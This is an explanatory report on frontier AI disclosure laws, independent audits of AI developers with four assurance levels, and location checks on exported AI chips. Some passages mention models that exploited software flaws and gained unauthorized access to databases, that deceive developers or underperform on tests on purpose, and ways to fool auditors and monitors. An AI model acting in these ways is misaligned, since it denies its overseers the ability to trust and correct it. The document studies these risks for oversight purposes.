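# Independent audits of frontier AI developers and location checks on AI chips: how they would work, what they would cost, and what they add to disclosure

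## Current disclosure rules and chip export controls

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have regulated them mainly through disclosure rules, which require developers to publish or report information about their models, safety practices and incidents. US export control law, which is separate and much older, restricts where companies may send the most powerful AI chips. Different officials administer the two sets of rules under different laws, but both groups rely heavily on companies' written reports about themselves.

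Third-party audits and location checks would reduce that dependence. In a third-party audit, an independent party with access to nonpublic evidence checks a developer's safety and security claims and practices against a stated standard. A location check establishes whether an exported chip is still where it is supposed to be, through a visit or by technical means. Supporters often describe both as steps to take once disclosure rules are working, but legislators have not followed that order. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would mandate location checks. The first state requirement for annual audits, in Illinois, starts only in 2028.

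### What developers must publish and report

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model has some duties, but most of the substantive ones fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

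A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Each new model also needs a transparency report. Smaller developers have to include little more than the release date, a way to contact them, and the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved.

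The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

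None of these rules sets a minimum level of safety. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company that did little and described it accurately would seem to comply.

Some information goes only to officials. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, which often happens before release. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.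 These reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will see only an annual summary without company names.

The threshold for an incident is high. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A developer would probably not have to report such an intrusion if it injured nobody and did modest damage, unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

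New York's RAISE Act was amended to closely match California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies the California law's thresholds and most of its wording. The original bill had also limited coverage to models whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Where the New York law still differs from California's, it is mostly stricter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support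 a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Large developers need the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than quarterly. They must also register, name their main owners and pay a share of the supervising office's costs.

That office, known as DIGIT, is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and has broad power to write rules, which DWT notes California's agency lacks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is open and that New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026.

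The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Act describes these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the detail. Companies may sign the code as one way to demonstrate compliance.

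A signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework and, for each model, a report on the risks it found and its reasons for accepting them. The public may receive much less, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only so far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Every provider of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of its training data. The American states instead have companies publish most of this safety information on a website. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, calls for a first report within five days, even if no one was physically harmed.

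| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
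| Public | Framework, and a transparency report for each model | Same | Training-data summary, and summaries of framework and model report where needed |
| Officials only | Internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | Same | Full framework and model report, incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
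| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the American laws, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for the largest developers. In both states, the penalty provisions for reporting failures and misleading statements apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must also report incidents and must not mislead, but these provisions set no civil penalty if it breaches either duty.

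### Who may check a published claim

Suppose a large developer releases a model and publishes two claims: that the model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon when its safeguards are off, and that users cannot persuade it to try when they are on. The evidence behind these claims includes test questions, transcripts, expert gradings and perhaps some awkward results that somebody judged unimportant.

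In California, the public sees a summary of the developer's assessment of a model. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not entitle the Office of Emergency Services to demand that version, question the staff who ran the tests, or test the model itself. The office regularly receives information about incidents and internal use, but not assessments of released models.

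The Attorney General has more grounds to act, since SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An investigation or lawsuit could uncover the underlying records, but the Attorney General would need a reason to start one, and that would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions.

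On November 10, 2026, Hochul launched a testing body, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University. One of its aims is to find out whether AI systems can produce dangerous results or be manipulated, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the center will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute. However, the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, a weakness identified in Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

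This matters a great deal for the bioweapon claim. The center's researchers could presumably attack the released model's safeguards, and one success would refute the second statement. They could do little to test the first, because that requires the version without safeguards, or at least the developer's own test records. DIGIT's rulemaking power might help a little. The Act mentions further "reporting or publication requirements", such as sending frameworks to the office, but a power to inspect would go well beyond these, and the Act contains none.

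Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 allows it to demand documents, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. Of the three laws, only the AI Act expressly gives a public authority the means to test both halves of the bioweapon claim.

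The Commission has the power to investigate models but no duty to examine every one. The AI Office may use this power when the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to look into systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Code of Practice makes outside testing more routine by saying that signatories should have independent external evaluators test their models. The company chooses the evaluators, and there are exceptions, for instance when it cannot find qualified ones.

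The American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, ban false statements but do not set up a system for checking them. The ban's main effect is to make lying riskier, which is useful, especially in companies where many employees know the truth. It does much less about honest error. A developer whose biology test was too easy might sincerely publish a false result, and both laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Without a lie or an incident, officials would have no reason to examine the test. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, punishes providers for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, but contains no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks.

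California's statute lets officials review reports and sue, but gives them almost no means of verifying industry claims. It therefore offers little support for the more generous description in *Trust but Verify*, which says the Californian approach empowers government bodies to verify those claims. The Carnegie report itself concedes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Illinois's SB 315, with its annual audits, and California's SB 813, with its voluntary credential for auditing bodies, both aim to fill this gap.

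Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes current federal measures as largely voluntary, and the bills in Congress that would require independent audits have not passed. Federal action could also undo state laws. The law firm DWT considers the New York and California statutes prime targets for a challenge under President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

### Export licences and the path of a chip

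Export controls apply to physical goods, which should make checking easier. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialized processors at a time, most of them designed by Nvidia, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. A covered chip is an advanced AI chip subject to these controls, or a product that contains one, such as a server.

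BIS decides which chips to restrict mainly by their total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The rule that BIS issued in October 2023 set the principal limit at 4,800. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit.

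A company that wants to send covered chips to a restricted destination must apply to BIS for a licence, unless an exception applies. The application identifies the end user and the quantity, and a separate statement declares what the chips are for. BIS can refuse, or approve with conditions. Before shipment, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details electronically and receives a transaction number as proof. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that an auditor or official can later check whether the export was proper by comparing these records with the invoice, the purchase order and the carrier's tracking data.

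From there, a chip can pass through several companies before it reaches a data center. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build the chips into servers, such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro. Many go through distributors, only a few of which are large. The distributors usually sell to resellers, which are very numerous, often small, and spread across the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip through this network.

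Legal responsibility also weakens along this path. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a distributor or reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that the buyer intends to divert them. BIS interprets that word fairly broadly. Warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and a seller may not protect itself by avoiding information. Foreign resellers are liable too, because American export law still applies to the chips abroad, but this liability can be hard to enforce. To track a chip that a foreign company owns, BIS may need to inspect the company's books or visit its premises, and both may be impractical without a formal arrangement with the foreign government.

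Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. Erich Grunewald, who studies export controls at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor lawfully imports the chips into a third country, often Malaysia. Somebody then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000. The documents for the initial import can all be in order because the violation happens when the chips leave the third country.

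BIS is poorly placed to notice if chips go missing. Its records show how many chips exporters have shipped to each end user, but not how many are still on site. The general record-keeping rules do not require customers to keep an inventory. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centers that hold a special pre-approved status. BIS also lacks the staff to inspect sites very often. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little.

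A visit can also fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already left for China.

Nobody knows precisely how many AI chips are diverted. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China covertly in three months. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be about 33,000 chips in a quarter, or some 130,000 a year. The two figures are compatible,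 but they cover different periods, black-market prices vary, and one busy quarter is a poor guide to a year. Both also depend on the traces that smugglers left.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That was hard to defend even then, because The New York Times had found vendors openly selling controlled H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and Singapore had charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Super Micro indictment has made the denial even harder to defend, although an indictment is an allegation. The size of the trade is more open to doubt than its existence. Nobody, including Nvidia, has good evidence of its size, because BIS keeps no running count of where exported chips are.

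## How an audit of a frontier developer would work

Outsiders who want to check a frontier developer's safety claims have to rely on the company's paperwork because the company holds the evidence. BIS has much the same problem with exported chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to that evidence under strict confidentiality, and grading each audit by how much confidence its findings deserve.

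The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former policy researcher at OpenAI. In January 2026, the month the paper came out, he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants every frontier developer to undergo outside audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he argues that AI companies should not judge their own work. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as a think tank that will run some pilot audits, build tools for auditors and help write detailed standards. It does not plan to become a regular auditor. Its staff helped with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard for outside evaluations. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one for audits.

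The paper is therefore a proposal by people who want audits to succeed. Its 48 authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that already test models for developers and might well carry out such audits. Most authors worked on particular sections, and only Brundage endorses every claim.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary document on AI safety after meeting President Trump. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Auditing and evaluating are different jobs, but the companies can keep this promise by hiring someone to do either.

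Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization that runs it. Most often, evaluators give a model a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. In an audit, which may include both, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organization meets a standard.

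Suppose a developer says that its model scored below a danger threshold on a biology test. An auditor would give the model a biology test, which is evaluation, and check that the company obtained the reported score with that model, which is verification. The auditor would also ask whether the threshold was sensible and whether anybody looked at the score before the company released the model.

### Why the authors want to cover the whole company

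Brundage and colleagues argue against auditing one model at a time, although it would be simpler, because an auditor can be right about a model and still be wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from examining a part, and they describe four ways it can happen.

A developer usually runs many systems at once, including older versions, research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who looks only at the best-known product could find it well controlled and miss a riskier system. Models used only inside the company are especially easy to miss because outsiders cannot buy access to them. However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February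 to March 2026)* (2026).

An audit may also go out of date if engineers later connect the model to a new tool, relax a filter or change its instructions, even if they leave its weights alone. A system can be riskier or safer than the model inside it. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still help with it when other software breaks the task into many innocent-looking steps, while strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low.

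The fourth error concerns security. A company might protect its public product well but its stored model weights poorly. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards, even if those safeguards received a favorable report. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters partly because unaccounted-for chips may point to an undisclosed training run. Governance covers who makes decisions, who can stop a release, and what pressures staff are under. Understanding it also helps auditors judge the other evidence. For example, a risk assessment deserves less trust if its author's boss had already announced the launch date.

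The argument is strongest for internal models and information security, where testing the public product can reveal very little. It is less clear whether outsiders can assess something as vague as a company's safety culture. One paper reported no known explicit third-party assessment of safety culture at any frontier developer as of January 2026.

### The audit, step by step

**Scope and standard.** The auditor and the company start with a contract that sets out the audit's aims, what the auditor may examine and how they will settle disputes. They also choose which risks to cover. Brundage and colleagues suggest four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security failures, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not address the last group.

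The harder choice is which standard to audit against. An auditor can measure a company against its own published framework, the law, or good industry practice. Because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, a developer that promised very little could easily pass an audit against its own framework. The paper therefore recommends that auditors apply good industry practice as well, but concedes that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet. It also recommends that auditors write down their questions and measures of success before they see results, and that they be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

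**Listing the claims.** Next, the auditor collects the statements to be checked. Some come from published frameworks and model reports. Others may come from a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers judged each major claim in an Anthropic risk report on three dimensions, including whether the company had provided adequate information. The claims must be specific, because an auditor can't verify a statement like "We take biosecurity seriously." Brundage and colleagues think vague claims are one reason outside evaluators have so far mostly measured models and seldom verified what companies said about them.

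**Secure access.** The company then has to give the auditor access to its systems while protecting its confidential information. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read the answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning steps. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights and architecture (its internal design). Some audit questions concern what could happen if the safeguards failed. For those, the auditor also needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has few or no safeguards and rarely refuses.

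The developer can protect this information in fairly ordinary ways. It can issue its own monitored laptops to auditors, require auditors to work on its premises, or divide sensitive material among them so that no auditor sees all of it. Companies considering a merger already use isolated "clean rooms" for similar purposes. More technical methods let each side keep its secrets from the other while a test runs, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such method only on small models. The auditor's questions need protection too, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to answer them well.

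In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk team, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). The researchers are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

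OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the work, evaluators may see saved model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible. Each firm has a limited assignment; Apollo, for instance, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The access is deep, but separate studies are not an audit of the company unless someone takes responsibility for what they leave out. Brundage and colleagues give that responsibility to a lead auditor, who may hire specialists but answers for the whole result.

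**Gathering evidence.** Auditors use documents, interviews, logs and tests because each can expose errors in the others. A release policy describes what ought to happen before a launch, an engineer can explain what people usually do, and a log may show what happened on a particular day. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it used public information, existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In a deeper audit, the auditors would also repeat some of the company's tests to see whether they got the same results.

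When weighing evidence, an auditor has to separate what it saw for itself from what the company told it. Under the proposal, if the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors may do. Current testing methods often miss dangerous abilities, and a model may deliberately underperform, so a few weeks of testing without bad findings is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

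Another difficulty is that some of the evidence is not public. METR noted that the Anthropic report it reviewed relied substantially on nonpublic material, including a staff survey and internal tests. METR had seen some of it, and said it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out. Disclosing these limits lets readers decide how much to rely on the review.

**Reporting.** The auditor first shows the company a draft of the report. The company may correct factual errors, supply evidence that the auditor missed and respond to the conclusions, but it may not rewrite them. The auditor records the company's objections and, where appropriate, includes them in the final report. Under the proposal, the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full text. The public would get a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The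 auditor would also attest that any summary the company published was fair.

Developers have usually had a lot of influence over what evaluators publish. But under its arrangement with METR, Anthropic cannot block publication, though it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrower reviews for Anthropic, still needs the company's approval to publish.

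**Following up on fixes.** An audit report should recommend how to fix the problems it found, and somebody should then check the fixes. In a small example, METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published an updated review that dealt with changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR promised another update if the final wording included anything that materially affected its opinion. These were changes to a document, which are much easier to check than changes to a developer's practices.

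Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit list the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as a particular model version and set of filters, and that the conclusions be downgraded automatically when those conditions change. Auditors might revisit governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it occurs, and automatically monitor settings that engineers change every day. Outside reviewers have begun to return regularly. METR, for example, published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and November.

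None of these steps forces a company to fix anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would probably agree, since they treat audits as a complement to regulation and say companies need strong incentives to meet the standards. A purely voluntary audit mainly helps the people who read about it if the developer can ignore the recommendations without consequence.

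### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who spent three years in the company could deserve much more trust than one who spent three weeks with a model, even if both followed all these steps. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Each level adds to the access and methods of the one below. Brundage and colleagues estimated the readiness dates in January 2026, and for AAL-3 and AAL-4 they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

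| | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a small number of months | Questions to several versions, with some safeguards on or off | Selected documents, written statements, key interviews | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access, removal of all safeguards, samples of training and testing logs | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
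| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware itself | Several independently chosen audit teams, inspections at short notice | Possibly late 2027 |

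At **AAL-1**, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without verifying them. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, safeguards that plainly fail, and obvious conflicts between a policy and its supporting documents, but cannot tell whether staff follow the policy or whether the company has undisclosed systems. The conclusion covers one system and quickly becomes outdated. AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other professions, but it is included because it still provides more assurance than the company's own word.

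An **AAL-2** auditor relies mainly on evidence it has examined directly. It checks most or all of the safety case and confirms that the model being tested is the one in use. These checks should uncover negligence, selective reporting of favorable results, and broken procedures in the areas the auditor examines. But the auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

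**AAL-3** removes the need for most of that trust. Everything the company does is potentially in scope, and the auditors stay for years. With a good account of how the company uses its computing power, they should detect large undisclosed training runs and most attempts at concealment. They still have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can would not rely on an AAL-3 audit.

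**AAL-4** is for that suspicious reader. The auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to fool them, and design their checks accordingly. The idea comes from arms control. The authors call this level "treaty-grade" because they think the United States and China might need this much certainty to rely on each other's commitments. In an interview (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage also discusses what he calls the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A developer could similarly give auditors a better-behaved model than the one its staff use.

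The main obstacle to AAL-3 and AAL-4 is that auditors have to establish that they have seen everything important. This is hard because small actions can have large effects. An engineer can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry model weights out of a building on a USB stick. In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

They describe AAL-1 as the "peak of current practices" and count METR's 2025 review for Anthropic among the first examples. Ordinary practice was well below AAL-1, since most evaluators had only the access available to the public. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That group could be defined as companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. They call for research and trials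 of the two highest levels, and do not yet say who should have to reach them.

The recent agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators more access than an AAL-1 audit involves. Whether they lead to AAL-2 audits will depend on how the evaluators use that access, for example whether they reproduce the company's tests, compare its decisions with its policies, and report against a stated standard. Anthropic's arrangement would not qualify as AAL-3, even though METR's staff work inside the company, because they are not allowed to see details of the model architecture.

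### One claim at each level

A developer might claim in its framework, or in a report to officials about the models it uses internally, that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons before staff could use it, and that the safeguards were on.

An auditor would first have to find out what this means. A model changes throughout its training, so "this model" has to refer to a particular version. The researchers who trained it could presumably use it from the beginning, so "staff" must mean everyone else. The last part is the most ambiguous. If the safeguards were on during the test, the company learned how the model behaves with them, but not what it could do for someone who got around them. If they were on when staff used the model, the company may have tested it properly with the safeguards off and switched them on afterward.

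If the company says that it meant staff use, the auditor has to establish that the test took place, that it used this version, that it finished before staff got access, and that every copy they could access had its safeguards on.

At AAL-1, the company would provide a summary of its test, its policy on internal releases and a signed statement with the dates. The auditor would put its own unpublished biology questions to the model, with the safeguards off and then on, and interview a manager about who approves staff access. The auditor might find that the model is more dangerous than the summary suggests, that the safeguards barely work, or that the summary refers to an older version. It would have to rely on the company's statements for the dates and for how the model was set up internally. If the auditor found no problems, a careful report would say that the safeguards worked on the version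 supplied, and that the company states that it ran its test before releasing the model internally.

For AAL-2, the auditor would ask for the records behind the signed statement. Suppose the test logs show that the biology test finished on March 14, but the access system shows that the first staff accounts opened on March 10. The claim that the test finished before staff got access would be false, even if the person who signed the statement believed it. The auditor would also repeat part of the test, look for signs that the model had underperformed on purpose, and compare statistical patterns in its answers with those in the answers of the version staff use.

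Interviews could matter just as much, because an engineer might mention that one team received an unfiltered copy after the filters kept blocking its legitimate work. An exception like this seems more likely than an elaborate lie to make the claim wrong, and it may not be written down anywhere. The AAL-2 auditor has a fair chance of finding it, but could miss a copy in a department it did not sample and would probably not notice skillfully altered logs.

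AAL-3 auditors would already be in the company when it trained the model. They could watch managers decide to open access to it, and compare the official list of internal copies with records of what the company's chips were doing. Running a model takes up chips, so heavy unexplained use might lead them to an unlisted copy. They would also receive an alert if an engineer switched off the filters six months later. To keep an unprotected copy secret, employees would have to interfere with the monitoring or conspire to get around it.

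AAL-4 auditors would plan for that conspiracy. The hardware would produce signed records of its own setup and activity, which employees could not change without detection. Several audit teams with no shared tools or suppliers would examine the records, inspectors would visit at short notice, and an employee who reported a hidden copy could collect a reward. The auditors could then state with great confidence that nobody had run an unprotected copy on the company's hardware before the test was over. It would be much harder for them to rule out a copy that somebody had smuggled out and was running elsewhere.

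## What auditors can establish with present methods

With present methods, auditors can settle many claims about what a company did, but far fewer about what a model can do or how it will behave after release. To confirm that a developer ran a safety test, an auditor needs the developer's records and people to interview. Confirming that a model cannot help make a biological weapon requires a test that would have exposed the ability if the model had it, and no technical standard exists for such a test.

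### Claims that records can settle

Auditors in other industries routinely check whether a company followed its own procedures, and most of their methods would work at an AI developer. To find out who approved a release, an auditor can compare the signed approval with the messages that preceded it, and ask the people involved what they had seen when they agreed. A safety test leaves several kinds of records, such as job schedules, saved answers and computing bills. A company could fake one of these fairly easily, but it would struggle to fake them all consistently.

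Auditors can check access controls more exactly. If a company says that only approved staff can copy its model weights, the auditor can draw a random sample of the accounts with that permission and ask to see the approval for each. If one account in twenty has no approval, a sample of 60 will include at least one unapproved account about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The auditor can also test the control by logging in to an account that lacks the permission and trying to copy a harmless file.

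Sampling works well here because an account does not change when an auditor picks it. The list of accounts must be complete, so an auditor who gets it from the company has to check it against another source, such as the system that grants the permissions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that rerunning a developer's own tests often exposes mistakes, such as scoring errors or results that change when a question is slightly reworded. To rerun a test properly, the auditor needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact questions and scoring rules. Even then, the results may differ slightly because models do not give the same answer every time.

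### Claims about what a model can or will do

One clear success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the model may have underperformed on purpose, or the testers may have worded the task badly or given it the wrong tools. Drawing out a model's full ability takes skill, and the Frontier Model Forum says that people who combine this skill with deep knowledge of a field like biology are scarce.

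The test may also measure the wrong thing. Questions about pathogens might show only that a model knows general microbiology, and a hacking exercise might reward puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack a real network. An auditor could confirm that a model scored 40 percent and still have little idea whether a model with that score is safe. This problem may be growing, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

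Predicting behavior after release is harder still, because rare failures matter when a product has many users. If a model does nothing wrong in 300 independent test runs, an auditor can be about 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 percent of such cases. A product that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail almost 10,000 times daily. The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful for recent models.

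A careful auditor would therefore claim only that a particular version of the model did not show the ability in specific tests, with specific tools and a specific amount of effort. This is useful, but most people take "the model is safe" to mean more.

### Limited access

Developers and auditors disagree about how much an auditor needs to see. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to provide only the minimum information needed. For tests that an outsider designs, it thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training may help. This position is too cautious for claims about dangerous abilities, because an auditor can hardly test those abilities on a model that refuses to answer.

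Access to files and models may not be enough either. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the journalist Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them none.

Some developers now give outside auditors internal access. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to review its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system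 in pilot review*. The researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

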